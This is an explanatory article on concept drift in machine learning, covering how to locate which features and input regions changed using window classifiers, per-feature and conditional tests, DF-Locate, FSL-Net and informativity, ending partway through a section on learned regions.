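# Explaining and localizing concept drift: which features and input regions changed

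## What does drift localization add to a drift alarm?

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that generates a system's data. It matters for machine learning because a model learns from past data, and new data can differ from it when customers change their habits, sensors age or spammers adopt new wording. Drift detection means deciding whether and when the distribution changed, and a detector's alarm often gives little more than the date of the change. Drift localization finds the data points or input regions that the change affected, and drift explanation describes the change so that a person can understand it. Methods for localization and explanation are much rarer than methods for detection. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) reviewed more than 130 publications in *Learning under Concept Drift* and found that every detection algorithm they compared could date a change, but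 only a few could locate it.

### Streams, windows and two kinds of drift

A data stream is a sequence of observations that arrive over time. Each observation has features, the properties the system records, and often a label, the answer a model should predict. For a spam filter, the features might be the words of a message, the sender's domain and the number of links, and the label is "spam" or "legitimate". The distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of features X and label Y. Drift means that this distribution changes over time.

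A single message gives almost no information about a distribution, so most methods compare batches. The before window holds data from before a suspected change, and the after window holds data from after it. The choice of windows limits which changes a comparison can find. Short windows hold little data, and long ones blur a gradual change. If the mail follows a yearly cycle and each window covers exactly one year, the two batches will look alike even though the distribution changed every week. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) gives a mathematical version of this case.

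The joint distribution splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), and either can change. If the company opens a web shop and stops hiring, it receives more delivery notices and fewer job applications, but a delivery notice is as legitimate as before. Only P(X), the mix of incoming messages, has changed, which is called virtual drift. If the company instead cancels its subscription to a trade newsletter that keeps arriving anyway, the mix stays the same, but the correct label for the same message changes from "legitimate" to "spam". This change in P(Y|X) is called real drift or, in some papers, concept shift. The two often occur together.

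Whether drift counts as real or virtual depends on what the system records. If the filter had a feature for "current subscriber", cancelling the newsletter would change that feature's value, and the same event would count as virtual drift. Lu and colleagues similarly mention changes in hidden variables as a possible cause of drift.

### What an operator can do with each answer

After an apparent change, an operator may want to know whether and when the data changed, how much, where, and in what way. Knowing the date lets the operator retrain the model on later data. The size of the change helps the operator choose a remedy. Lu and colleagues suggest adjusting the existing model after a mild change and training a new one after a severe change, though they add that few adaptation methods use this information so far.

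Knowing where drift occurred lets an operator keep old examples that are still valid. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 10, where the border between two classes moves from the line x₁ + x₂ = 8 to the line x₁ + x₂ = 9. Only points in the strip between the lines change class. The strip covers 8.5% of the square, so an operator who knows only when the drift occurred and discards every old example loses more than ten valid examples for each obsolete one. An operator who also knows the strip can delete only the old examples inside it. An old model may also remain usable outside the strip. In quality control, locating the drift can help identify faulty products, since the affected data points may be those products.

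Sometimes the location is of little help. The survey *One or two things we know about concept drift* (2024), by Fabian Hinder, Valerie Vaquet and Barbara Hammer, gives the example of a degrading sensor that distorts every measurement after a certain moment. Localization would mark all the new data, but to replace the right part, the operator needs to know which sensor changed and how its readings moved. Drift can also be only a new correlation between features that each look normal alone, and a person who inspects them one at a time will hardly notice it.

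Localization also needs more data than detection. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) reports a simulation with five categories of data, two of which drifted. With 500 points per window, the test clearly detected drift, but the method identified exactly the right two categories in only 61% of runs. This rose to 83% with 1,000 points and 98% with 5,000. These figures come from one artificial scenario and one threshold, but localization would be expected to need more data because each region or category contains only part of it.

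### Drift as dependence between data and time

The definition of drift compares whole distributions and offers no obvious way to talk about a single message. A result from the same 2019 paper provides one. Hinder and colleagues attach to each data point the time T at which it arrived and treat that time as a random variable like any other. They prove that drift exists exactly when data and time are statistically dependent, apart from changes so brief that no sample would ever catch them. In symbols, there must be some set A of data points and some time window W for which

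P(X ∈ A, T ∈ W) ≠ P(X ∈ A) · P(T ∈ W).

For example, suppose the company samples 1,000 messages from each window. Delivery notices rise from 50 to 150, job applications fall from 150 to 50, and the other 800 messages in each window keep the same mix. Delivery notices make up 10% of all 2,000 messages, and half of all messages come from the after window, so if message type and window were independent, 5% of all messages would be delivery notices from the after window. The actual figure is 7.5%. A delivery notice has a 75% chance of coming from the after window, compared with 25% for a job application and 50% for any other message.

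This reversal turns the hard problem of comparing two distributions over many features into an ordinary prediction task. One trains a window classifier, a model that predicts from a data point alone which window it came from. (Older papers call it a virtual classifier, which is unrelated to virtual drift.) The data changed wherever the predicted probability of a window differs from that window's overall share of the data. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026) define the affected points this way in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, as those for which P(T|X = x) differs from P(T). This idea leads to the drift locus, a set of inputs outside which nothing changed.

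A prediction that departs from 50% may still be luck. Statisticians check for this with a two-sample test, a procedure for deciding whether two batches of data come from the same distribution. The test reduces the difference between the batches to one number and computes a p-value, the probability of a number at least that large if the distributions were identical. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 0.05, the statistician rejects the hypothesis of no change. The threshold caps the rate of false alarms. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real change.

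Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, study a test that consists only of such a classifier. The test labels every point from one window 0 and every point from the other 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy must be measured on held-out points because a flexible model can memorise which window each training point came from. If nothing changed, the labels are unrelated to the data, so no classifier can do better than guessing on held-out points except by luck. With equal windows, the accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), where n is the number of held-out points.

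In the mail example, even the best possible window classifier would reach only 55% accuracy, because four fifths of the messages carry no information about time. With 1,000 held-out messages, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and 55% gives a p-value of about 0.001. With 100 messages, the standard deviation is 5 points, the p-value is about 0.16, and the same change could be mistaken for noise. Accuracy can therefore be low even when a small part of the data has changed a lot.

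Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that the classifier's individual predictions also indicate where the two distributions differ, and that its internal weights can show which features matter. This is easy to read from a decision tree, a classifier that sorts inputs by yes-or-no conditions on single features, such as "more than three links", until each input reaches an end point, or leaf. Each leaf corresponds to a box-shaped region of the input space, and the ratio of before to after points in the leaf measures drift in that region.

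Classifier accuracy above chance is evidence of a change, but accuracy at chance is not evidence that nothing changed, since the classifier may be unsuited to detecting the difference. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) analyses a linear classifier that has accuracy above one half only when the means of the two distributions differ. Such a model could miss a change in how two features vary together if the means stayed the same, while a more flexible model could still detect it.

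Windows of unequal size can also hide drift from a classifier's accuracy score, a problem that *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) treats formally. Suppose nine tenths of the mail comes from the before window, and delivery notices are three times as common in the after window. Most of the notices in the pooled data are still from the before window, so the most accurate classifier assigns every message to that window and scores 90%, as it would without drift. Using windows of equal size avoids the problem, as does scoring the classifier by the average of its error rates on the two windows.

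A window classifier that receives only the features cannot find purely real drift. The cancelled newsletter, for example, looks the same in both windows. Adding the label to the classifier's inputs reveals the change, but virtual and real drift then both raise the accuracy, so the result does not distinguish them. *One or two things we know about concept drift* describes real drift as the narrower case in which label and time depend on each other given the features.

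Researchers usually test a localization method by planting a change in known data points and having the method give every point a drift score. They commonly measure performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen affected point scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hinder and colleagues used ROC-AUC in their 2026 experiments, including one on photographs where only the direction a fish faced changed. They had to use 250 images per window, with 98 affected images in all, because no method did better than chance on smaller samples.

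### Why a model's error is a poor guide to where the data changed

The largest family of drift detectors monitors the error rate of the model in use rather than the data distribution. This is reasonable for an operator who only wants to know when to retrain, and because the error rate is computed from labels, monitoring it may detect the cancelled newsletter. However, the error rate is a weak guide to where the drift occurred.

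A drift alarm that monitors overall error can miss a change confined to a small subgroup. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) simulated loan applications and changed the approval rule in one randomly chosen subgroup. When the subgroup made up 2% of the data, overall accuracy fell by about 2% while accuracy inside the subgroup fell to zero. They then ran four common error-based detectors on subgroups of many sizes, with 100 experiments per size, half of them without drift. All four were close to perfect once the subgroup reached roughly 10% of the data, and none was satisfactory below that. The detectors failed by missing changes, not by raising more false alarms. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this, since the team had tuned each detector on the same benchmark.

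The error can also rise when no label rule has changed. Suppose the spam filter has always misjudged 30% of delivery notices and 2% of everything else. When notices go from 50 to 150 in every 1,000 messages, its overall error climbs from 3.4% to 6.2%. The error rate within each kind of message stays the same, so a map of error rates by region would show no change. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) tested eight types of model on eleven datasets and found that virtual drift alone lowered accuracy in nearly every combination. They also show that a model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same, and that the best possible model can change while the error stays the same.

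Real drift can reduce the error. Suppose a spam filter has been wrongly blocking a newsletter that a user subscribes to. When the user cancels the subscription, blocking the newsletter becomes correct, so the error falls in the one place where the relation between messages and labels changed. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) reports that some error-based detectors also raise alarms when the error falls, which doesn't help an operator who is looking for a fault. The study recommends that detectors examine the distribution of the data as well as the error curve.

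Computing an error also requires knowing the right answer, and in most systems people check only a small share of cases. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) divides a limited labelling budget between exploring the input space and sampling more closely in the regions that look most informative.

Monitoring each region separately removes some of the dilution. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) assigns an independent error detector to each cluster of similar inputs. In its experiments, detectors in stable clusters kept extending their windows of valid data, while those in drifting clusters reset repeatedly. Comparison runs suggested that the number of detectors did not explain the gain and that the clusters had to match meaningful regions. This method therefore requires a good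 partition of the input space before the errors can be used to locate drift, whereas a window classifier such as a decision tree can learn its partition from the change itself.

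## Which features changed?

The simplest way to find the changed features is to test them one at a time. The usual test for a numerical feature is the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which compares the feature's values in the before and after windows. *One or two things we know about concept drift* describes how drift detectors run it on each feature.

For a feature such as the length of an email in words, the test computes the share of messages shorter than each possible length. This gives one curve per window, rising from 0 to 1, and the test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If 48% of the before messages and 58% of the after messages have fewer than 200 words, and the curves are nowhere further apart, the gap is 0.10. When a continuous feature has not changed, the probability of a given gap in large samples depends only on the window sizes and not on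 the shape of the feature's distribution, so a standard formula gives the p-value. With 1,000 messages per window, a gap of 0.10 has a p-value of about 0.0001, and any gap above 0.061 has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The operator repeats the test for every feature and lists those with p-values below the threshold.

The method is fast, needs no labels and produces a list that anyone can read. But it raises too many false alarms when there are many features, and it misses changes in how features vary together.

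### False alarms and hidden correlations

At a threshold of 0.05, one unchanged feature in twenty will look changed by chance. With 100 unchanged features, tested independently, an operator should expect 5 false alarms, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 features, each p-value must fall below 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which keeps the probability of any false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the features are independent. The stricter threshold also reduces the test's power to detect real changes. With 1,000 messages per window, the gap between the curves must now exceed 0.091 instead of 0.061, so the test would probably miss a feature with a true gap of 0.075. Restoring the old sensitivity would take about 2.25 times as much data. The required gap grows slowly with the number of features,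 reaching 0.114 for 10,000.

In the survey's experiments, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer used the lowest p-value among all features as a batch's drift score, and added increasing numbers of pure noise features to a dataset in which two features drifted. Each batch held 250 points, and they repeated the comparison 500 times. As the number of noise features grew, the scores of drifting batches stayed about the same, but those of unchanged batches looked increasingly like drift. A Bonferroni correction cannot fix this overlap because, for a given number of features, it rescales every batch's score by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. With two methods that examine all features jointly, one of them a window classifier, the scores of unchanged batches held steady, but real drift became harder to recognise. Hinder and colleagues advise against feature-by-feature detectors when the data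 have many dimensions and false alarms are a serious problem.

More data does not help a KS test on individual features detect a change in correlation. Suppose two features each follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation flips from 0.8 to −0.8. Before the change, a high value of one usually came with a high value of the other, and afterwards it usually comes with a low one. Each feature on its own still has the same distribution, so the test will flag it no more often than an unchanged feature. Yet the change is large enough that a window classifier that only checked whether the two values had the same sign would assign 79.5% of points to the correct window.

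Two of the survey's three artificial datasets contain changes of this kind. In one, the covariance of a normal distribution changes sign, and in the other, a shape made of two overlapping squares rotates by 90 degrees. The KS detector performed close to chance on both datasets at every drift strength. In the third dataset, a square moves along its diagonal, which shifts both features. The detector performed better on this dataset as the square moved farther.

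An analyst who suspects such changes can also test products of features. In the example, the average product of the two features falls from 0.8 to −0.8, which a KS test would detect easily. But 100 features form 4,950 pairs, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to about 0.00001, and testing pairs could still miss a change that involves three features at once. The analyst can also test random mixtures of features, but according to the survey this does not work well in practice.

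### Marginal and conditional drift magnitude

A p-value measures the evidence for a change, not its size. With enough data, a trivial change gets a tiny p-value. Drift magnitude is the distance between the distributions of the two windows, and one common choice of distance is total variation. Writing P₀ for the before distribution and P₁ for the after distribution, the marginal drift magnitude of feature i is

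M(i) = ½ · Σₐ |P₀(Xᵢ = a) − P₁(Xᵢ = a)|,

where the sum runs over all values a of the feature. For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. The result is 0 if the feature's distribution is the same in both windows and 1 if the windows share no values. In the earlier mail example, delivery notices rose from 5% to 15% of messages and job applications fell from 15% to 5%, so the marginal magnitude of the message type is ½ · (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10.

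With windows of equal size, the window classifier's best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ · M, where M is the total variation distance between the windows on the features that the classifier receives. For the message type, this gives 55%, as before. For the two features whose correlation flips, M is 0 for each feature alone but 0.59 for the two together.

Conditional drift magnitude measures how much the distribution of one feature changed among cases that agree on all the others. Let R stand for the other features and r for one combination of their values. Then

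M(i | R) = Σᵣ w(r) · ½ · Σₐ |P₀(Xᵢ = a | R = r) − P₁(Xᵢ = a | R = r)|,

where the weight w(r) is the average of P₀(r) and P₁(r). In the correlation example, when one feature equals 1, the other is centred on 0.8 before the change and on −0.8 after it, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both cases. The distance between those two distributions is 0.82. When the first feature equals 0, the second has the same distribution in both windows and the distance is 0. The average over all values is 0.59, for either feature given the other.

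Marginal magnitude is easy to estimate by counting, but conditional magnitude usually isn't. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion possible combinations, and most of those that occur will occur only once. A practical method therefore has to pool data from similar cases or fit a model.

### Testing each feature given all the others

An attacker can exploit the weakness of feature-by-feature tests. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Feature Shift Detection*, consider a network of sensors in which an adversary controls some of the devices and replays their readings from an earlier day. Each compromised sensor still produces its usual distribution of values. However, the adversary cannot observe the rest of the network, so the replayed readings no longer fit those of the neighbouring sensors. Detecting the attack from this mismatch requires that some sensors remain uncompromised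 and that the sensors' readings depend on one another. If all the readings were independent, a replay would leave no statistical trace.

For each feature j, the proposed test's null hypothesis is that the feature's distribution given all the other features is the same in both windows, i.e. P₀(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = P₁(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) for every x₋ⱼ, where x₋ⱼ denotes the values of all features except j. The test statistic averages a distance between these two conditional distributions over many values of x₋ⱼ, so the conditional drift magnitude above is one such statistic.

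Kulinski and colleagues compare several ways of estimating this. One finds the data points in each window whose other features are closest to x₋ⱼ, then uses the KS statistic to compare the two sets of feature j values. This method assumes little about the data, but with many features even the nearest points may be far away. Another fits a probability model, such as a multivariate normal distribution, to each window and compares the models' conditional distributions.

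The most efficient approach also fits a model to each window but compares what statisticians call its score, the gradient of the log density with respect to the input. It rests on a short calculation. The log density of a whole data point splits into two terms:

log p(x) = log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) + log p(x₋ⱼ).

The second term does not contain xⱼ, so its derivative with respect to xⱼ is zero. The joint and conditional log densities therefore have the same derivative with respect to xⱼ. A single gradient calculation gives this derivative for every feature, even for a deep neural network. The test statistic for feature j is the average squared difference between the two models' derivatives.

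For the two features whose correlation flips, the derivative with respect to x₁ is −(x₁ − 0.8x₂)/0.36 before the change and −(x₁ + 0.8x₂)/0.36 after it. The difference is about 4.4x₂, and its mean square is about 19.8. The value for x₂ is the same by symmetry, so the test detects the change but does not attribute it to one feature more than the other.

To estimate how large the statistic gets by chance, the method pools both windows, repeatedly draws two new samples from the pool and recomputes the statistic. It raises an alarm if any feature's statistic exceeds a Bonferroni-corrected threshold, and reports the feature with the largest statistic. When several sensors may be compromised, it reports the k features with the largest statistics, with k chosen by the user.

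The main simulations used 25 sensors connected in four different patterns, and the method had to identify the one sensor that was replayed. The difficulty depended on the mutual information between that sensor and the rest, which measures how much can be learned about it from the other readings. At a mutual information of 0.2, the score-based test had a precision of 0.93 (the share of flagged sensors that were correct) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of attacks in which it identified the right sensor). Its recall fell to 0.55 at a mutual information of 0.05 and to 0.13 at 0.01. Feature-by-feature KS tests had a recall of 0.00 throughout, as expected, since the attack leaves each sensor's own distribution unchanged. The score-based test took 0.044 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the same kind of model with a KS statistic.

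Finding three compromised sensors was harder. Even with k set correctly to three and a mutual information of 0.2, precision was between 0.71 and 0.74 in three of the network patterns and 0.44 in the fourth, where the connections were random. In another experiment, on a simulated stream, short windows of 200 or 400 points were generally best for detecting a change, but longer ones were better for finding the compromised sensors. When every sensor was connected to every other, recall for the three compromised sensors rose from 0.21 with 200 points to 0.76 with 1,000.

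The method worked on real measurements only after the researchers removed the time order. They used data on household energy, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths in ten US states. In their original order, these data drift constantly even without an attack, and the standard version of the test raised an alarm in every run. A second version accounted for normal fluctuation by setting its threshold from comparisons between stretches of clean data from different times. It detected 9% of the attacks on the energy data, 2% on the gas data and none on the COVID-19 data. A deep model raised detection on the energy data to 63%, but it identified the right sensor in only 4% of the attacks. Shuffling the rows at random erases natural drift but keeps the relations between sensors. On the shuffled data, the second version identified the right sensor in 96% of the attacks on the energy data and 75% on the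 gas data. The conditional test can thus find the changed feature when only that feature changes, but telling an attack from ordinary drift requires further assumptions about ordinary drift.

### Removing features until the windows look alike

Another way to find the changed features is to train a window classifier, which can use any combination of features that separates the windows. However, it is hard to derive a list of changed features from the classifier. A ranking by importance has no natural cut-off, and a feature that changed a lot can mask one that changed a little. For example, if the sender's domain is enough to tell which window most messages came from, a decision tree may make little use of subject lines, even if they have become slightly longer.

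DF-Locate solves this by repetition. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as half of DataFix, a system whose other half repairs the corrupted values. DF-Locate trains a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to tell the before window from the after window. It trains on 80% of the data and tests on the other 20%, and does this five times with a different fifth held out each time. Doubling the held-out accuracy and subtracting 1 gives an estimate of the total variation distance between the windows, so 80% accuracy corresponds to a distance of 0.6.

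Next, the algorithm ranks the features by how much the trees' splits on each one helped separate the windows. It removes features from the top of the ranking until their combined share of the total importance reaches a fixed fraction of the estimated distance. With a fraction of 0.1 and a distance of 0.6, it removes the top features that together hold 6% of the importance. It never removes a feature of below-average importance. Then it trains a new forest on the remaining features. As the windows become harder to tell apart, it removes fewer features per round. It stops when the estimated distance falls to 0.02, when it finds nothing more to remove, or when half of the features are gone.

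By then it may also have removed some features that had not changed. A final step therefore plots the remaining distance against the number of removed features and finds the knee, the point after which further removals hardly reduce the distance. Only the features removed up to that point count as changed.

Barrabés and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the features have changed, because otherwise it can be impossible to tell which ones did. Suppose someone shuffles the rows of certain columns in a table of patients, all in the same way, so that the values in these columns now belong to the wrong patients. The columns within each group, shuffled or untouched, still fit one another, but the link between the two groups is broken. If each group holds half of the columns, no one can tell from the data which group was shuffled.

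The tests of DF-Locate used twelve datasets with 8 to 198,473 features each, including sensor readings, images, medical traits, and human and dog DNA. Each test split a dataset at random into two halves and corrupted 5%, 10% or 25% of the features in one half. The ten types of corruption included random values, added noise, shuffled columns, and values predicted by a nearest-neighbour model from the rest of the data. The measure was the F-1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

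DF-Locate had the best overall F-1 score among nine methods, including four conditional tests from Kulinski and colleagues, which did worse even when given the true number of corrupted features. Methods that score each feature separately failed completely on shuffled columns, where only the correlations change. DF-Locate usually found the shuffled columns in the twelve datasets, but in a separate set of fifteen simulations its scores were lowest on three of the four where only correlations had changed. The survey on drift detection reports that its random-forest window classifier also had trouble when the correlation between two normal features changed sign. No split on one feature separates the windows in that case, so each tree has to make a useless split before it can make a useful one.

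Training dozens of forests on wide tables is slow. In *Feature Shift Localization Network*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) replaced this repeated training with a neural network, FSL-Net, which they trained once on 1,350 datasets with artificial corruptions and which needs no retraining for a new pair of windows. The network summarises each window using means, histograms and learned statistics, some of which capture relations between features. It then compares the two summaries and estimates the probability that each feature changed. The label can be included as another feature, but a change in its relation to the inputs requires separate methods.

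On the benchmark from 2023, FSL-Net had a mean F-1 score of 0.894, about the same as DF-Locate, and ran about 36 times faster on average. On a table of medical traits from the UK Biobank, DF-Locate took up to 13 hours and FSL-Net took 2 minutes. FSL-Net was more accurate on the tables with the most features, while DF-Locate was better at finding very small changes in values. On two other image collections, FSL-Net scored 0.957 to DF-Locate's 0.891 on the first and 0.972 to 0.981 on the second. Simple statistics without the trained comparison network had an F-1 score of only 0.307.

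These scores come from a favourable setting, because the two halves of each dataset come from the same source and differ only in the planted corruption. In a stream where many features drift a little, the smallest set of features whose removal makes the windows match could include most of the features. The conditional test's failures on unshuffled time series suggest how much this matters, and neither the DF-Locate benchmark nor the FSL-Net benchmark includes such data.

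### Redundant features and competing answers

Even with unlimited data, the question "which feature changed?" can have several correct answers. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, in *On the Fine Structure of Drifting Features*, analyse this with two concepts from feature selection, the study of which inputs a prediction needs. Here, the features are used to predict when a data point arrived. A feature is strongly relevant to the drift if it adds information about the arrival time even when all the other features are known. It is weakly relevant if it adds information only when some of the others are missing. With two windows, the conditional test checks for strong relevance.

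Suppose a table records the outdoor temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the weather gets warmer. Both columns drift, but neither adds information once the other is known, so both are weakly rather than strongly relevant. A perfect conditional test would report that no feature changed, because the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit is the same in both windows.

Hinder and colleagues call a set of features drift-inducing if the remaining features add no information about the time once the set is known. If no feature can be dropped from the set, it is minimal and amounts to a shortest explanation of the drift. The two temperature columns have two such sets, Celsius alone and Fahrenheit alone, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Hinder and colleagues prove that every minimal set contains all strongly relevant features. They also prove that these features form the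 only minimal set if every combination of feature values has a positive probability density. The temperature columns violate this condition because 20 °C can never appear next to 100 °F.

Two separate thermometers with small independent errors would satisfy the condition, so in theory the answer is unique and includes both, but this is of little practical use. Suppose the temperature rises by half its standard deviation and each thermometer has an error one fifth as large as that rise. The best window classifier reaches 59.8% accuracy with one thermometer, and adding the second improves this by about 0.02 percentage points. That gain is too small to detect in an ordinary sample, and slight sampling variation could determine which thermometer a method reports.

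A feature can be strongly relevant even if its own distribution has not changed. Suppose a building's heating demand depends on the outdoor temperature, and the heating meter starts to read too high. The temperature has the same distribution as before, but it helps to identify readings that are too high for the weather, so it belongs to the drift-inducing set along with the meter reading. A drift-inducing feature is therefore not necessarily a cause of the drift, and finding causes requires additional assumptions.

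The paper's experiments suggest that these sets are hard to find from data. Hinder and colleagues generated random networks of 35 features, shifted between one and five of them directly, and drew samples of 500 points. The best method was Boruta, which compares a feature's importance with that of randomly shuffled copies. Its median ROC-AUC for drift-inducing features was 0.99 when a single feature had shifted and there were few links between features, but 0.60 with five shifted features and many links. It was better at finding the features that had shifted directly, with medians between 0.80 and 0.99. The tree ensemble's unadjusted importance scores, similar to those DF-Locate uses in each round, had medians between 0.49 and 0.59 for drift-inducing features, hardly better than chance. These results don't test DF-Locate directly, because it retrains after each removal and looks for a different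 set, but they are a reason to distrust a single ranking. Results for different samples from the same network varied nearly as much as results across all networks.

The table compares what each approach would output with unlimited data. DF-Locate and FSL-Net are designed to find the smallest set of features whose removal makes the windows match. In the last row, two sensors are directly linked if they still depend on each other when all the other readings are known.

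| What happened | KS test on each feature | Test given all other features | Smallest set to remove | Smallest drift-inducing set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A temperature recorded in °C and °F rises | Both | Neither | Both | Either one |
| The correlation of two features flips | Neither | Both | Either one | Both |
| One of several linked sensors replays old readings | None | That sensor and those directly linked to it | That sensor | That sensor and those directly linked to it |

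The choice between these answers depends on the operator's goal. An engineer who wants to disconnect a compromised sensor needs the smallest set to remove. An analyst who wants a short description of the drift needs a minimal drift-inducing set, but should also list the features that could replace its members. If the analyst reports only the Celsius column, a colleague may keep using the Fahrenheit column, believing it is unaffected.

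## Which regions of the input space changed?

An operator cannot tell from a list of changed features which data points the change affected. Suppose a company draws 1,000 messages from before a change and 1,000 from after it, and sorts them into four groups by length and number of links. Within each group, the messages from before and after the change look the same.

| Region | Before | After | Share from the after window | Informativity |
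|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, few links | 300 | 300 | 50% | 0 bits |
| Long, many links | 400 | 400 | 50% | 0 bits |
| Short, few links | 200 | 50 | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Short, many links | 100 | 250 | 71% | 0.14 bits |

A test on each feature would flag the number of links, because the number of messages with few links fell from 500 to 350. Length alone shows no change, because each window contains 300 short messages. Yet the drift affects only the 600 short messages and none of the 1,400 long ones, so length separates the changed data from the rest.

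### The minimal drift locus

*One or two things we know about concept drift* defines a drift locus as a set that holds the same share of the data in both windows, with the data outside it following the same distribution in both. The short messages meet both conditions, since they make up 30% of each window and the distribution of long messages has not changed. The short messages with few links do not form a drift locus on their own, because their share falls from 20% to 5%.

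The whole input space always meets the conditions for a drift locus, so meeting them is not enough to locate the drift. Localization therefore means finding the minimal drift locus, which every other drift locus contains, apart from sets of probability zero. In the example, this is the set of short messages.

Several sets of features can explain the same drift equally well, but the minimal drift locus is unique in all practically relevant cases. For two windows, it is the set of all places whose share of the data changed. For any small area outside a drift locus, the area's share of all data equals the share outside the locus multiplied by the area's share of that outside data. Both factors are the same in the two windows, so the area's share is too. Every drift locus must therefore contain all the places whose share changed. The set of these places is itself a drift locus, so it is the smallest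 one. It is empty only if there is no drift.

The definition can give correct answers that are of little use. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean moves from 0 to 1. The two bell curves cross only at 0.5, so the density changed everywhere else and the minimal locus is practically the whole line. Similarly, if a new kind of message makes up a fifth of the after window, every other kind loses a fifth of its share. The whole input space is then in the locus, although the operator would probably say that only the new messages are different.

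### Informativity

An operator in this position needs to know how strongly each place changed. Informativity measures how much a point's location reveals about the window it came from. It compares the probability of each window at the location x with that window's overall share of the data:

I(x) = Σ P(T = w | X = x) · log₂ [P(T = w | X = x) / P(T = w)],

where the sum runs over the windows w. For short messages with few links, this gives 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.28 bits. For short messages with many links it gives 0.14 bits, and for long messages 0. With two windows of equal size, the maximum is 1 bit, for a place where all data come from one window. For other cases, the survey uses a normalised version that also runs from 0 to 1.

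The average informativity of all 2,000 messages is 0.06 bits. In theory, the average is zero exactly when there is no drift, and a point has positive informativity exactly when it belongs to the minimal drift locus. Informativity can also be used to rank places when the locus covers the whole input space. For the moving normal distribution, it is 0.04 bits at 0 and 0.61 bits at 3. When a new kind of message makes up a fifth of the after window, each new message has an informativity of 1 bit and each message of an old kind has 0.01 bits.

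Calculating these values exactly requires the true probabilities. In practice, a method has to estimate those probabilities from the points near x, and the methods differ mainly in how they define "near".

### Fixed cells and nearest neighbours

The simplest approach is to divide the input space into cells and count the points from each window in each cell. This only reveals changes that move data between cells. If a single cell contained all the short messages, its count would be 300 in both windows, and the drift would not show up. Smaller cells reduce this risk but contain fewer points, so their counts are noisier.

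The kdq-tree, from 2006, is one of the oldest localization methods. According to the survey, the algorithm takes the features in turn and splits each cell at the midpoint of the current feature's range, as long as the cell contains enough data. It then compares the numbers of points from the two windows in each final cell using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. In the symmetric version, a cell with a share p of the before window and q of the after window contributes (p − q) · ln(p/q). This contribution is 0.21 for short messages with few links, 0.14 for short messages with many links and 0 for the rest.

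The algorithm marks a cell as drifting if its score exceeds a threshold. According to the survey's preprint, this threshold comes from a scan statistic, a test that accounts for searching many regions. The published version describes a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how high the scores get by chance.

Suppose the border between short and long messages is the midpoint of the length scale, and the border between few and many links is the midpoint of the link scale. A kdq-tree that first cuts on length produces one cell with 700 messages from each window and another with 300 from each. Neither cell shows any drift, but cutting both on the number of links produces the four regions in the table.

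The result is worse if the border between short and long messages lies at 30% of the length scale and the long messages are spread evenly above it. The cut at 50% then puts 171 unaffected long messages into the same cell as the short messages with few links. The after window's share in this cell rises from 20% to 32%, and informativity falls from 0.28 to 0.09 bits. Further cuts could separate the groups again, but each one leaves fewer points per cell.

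A kdq-tree also splits on features unrelated to the drift. If each split halves the data and a cell must keep at least 50 points, 2,000 points allow only five rounds of splits. With 20 features, the tree would never split on 15 of them, and it might miss a change in those features.

LDD-DIS, a method from 2017, uses neighbourhoods instead of cells. It calculates a local drift degree for each point by finding the point's k nearest neighbours, dividing the number from the point's own window by the number from the other window, and subtracting 1. Well inside the region of short messages with few links, an old message has about four old neighbours for every new one, so its degree is 4 − 1 = 3. A new message in the same place has a degree of 1/4 − 1 = −0.75. For short messages with many links, the degree is 1.5 for new messages and −0.6 for old ones. For long messages, it is about 0.

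Without drift and with a large k, these scores approximately follow a normal distribution. The algorithm estimates their mean and spread by shuffling the window labels, then flags the points whose scores are too extreme. With k = 20 neighbours, the share from one window varies by about 11 percentage points from chance alone. A larger k reduces this noise, but the neighbourhood may then extend into regions that did not change. Features that are irrelevant to the drift also affect which points count as neighbours, and LDD-DIS cannot ignore them.

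### Learning the regions from the change

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *Localization of Concept Drift*, described the problem as largely unsolved and reduced it to supervised learning. Their model-based localization trains a classifier to predict which window a point came from, then uses the predicted probabilities to calculate each point's informativity. The same theory covers the older methods, because the share of a point's neighbours that come from one window is the prediction of a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the share of points in a cell that come from one window is the prediction of a decision tree with fixed cuts.

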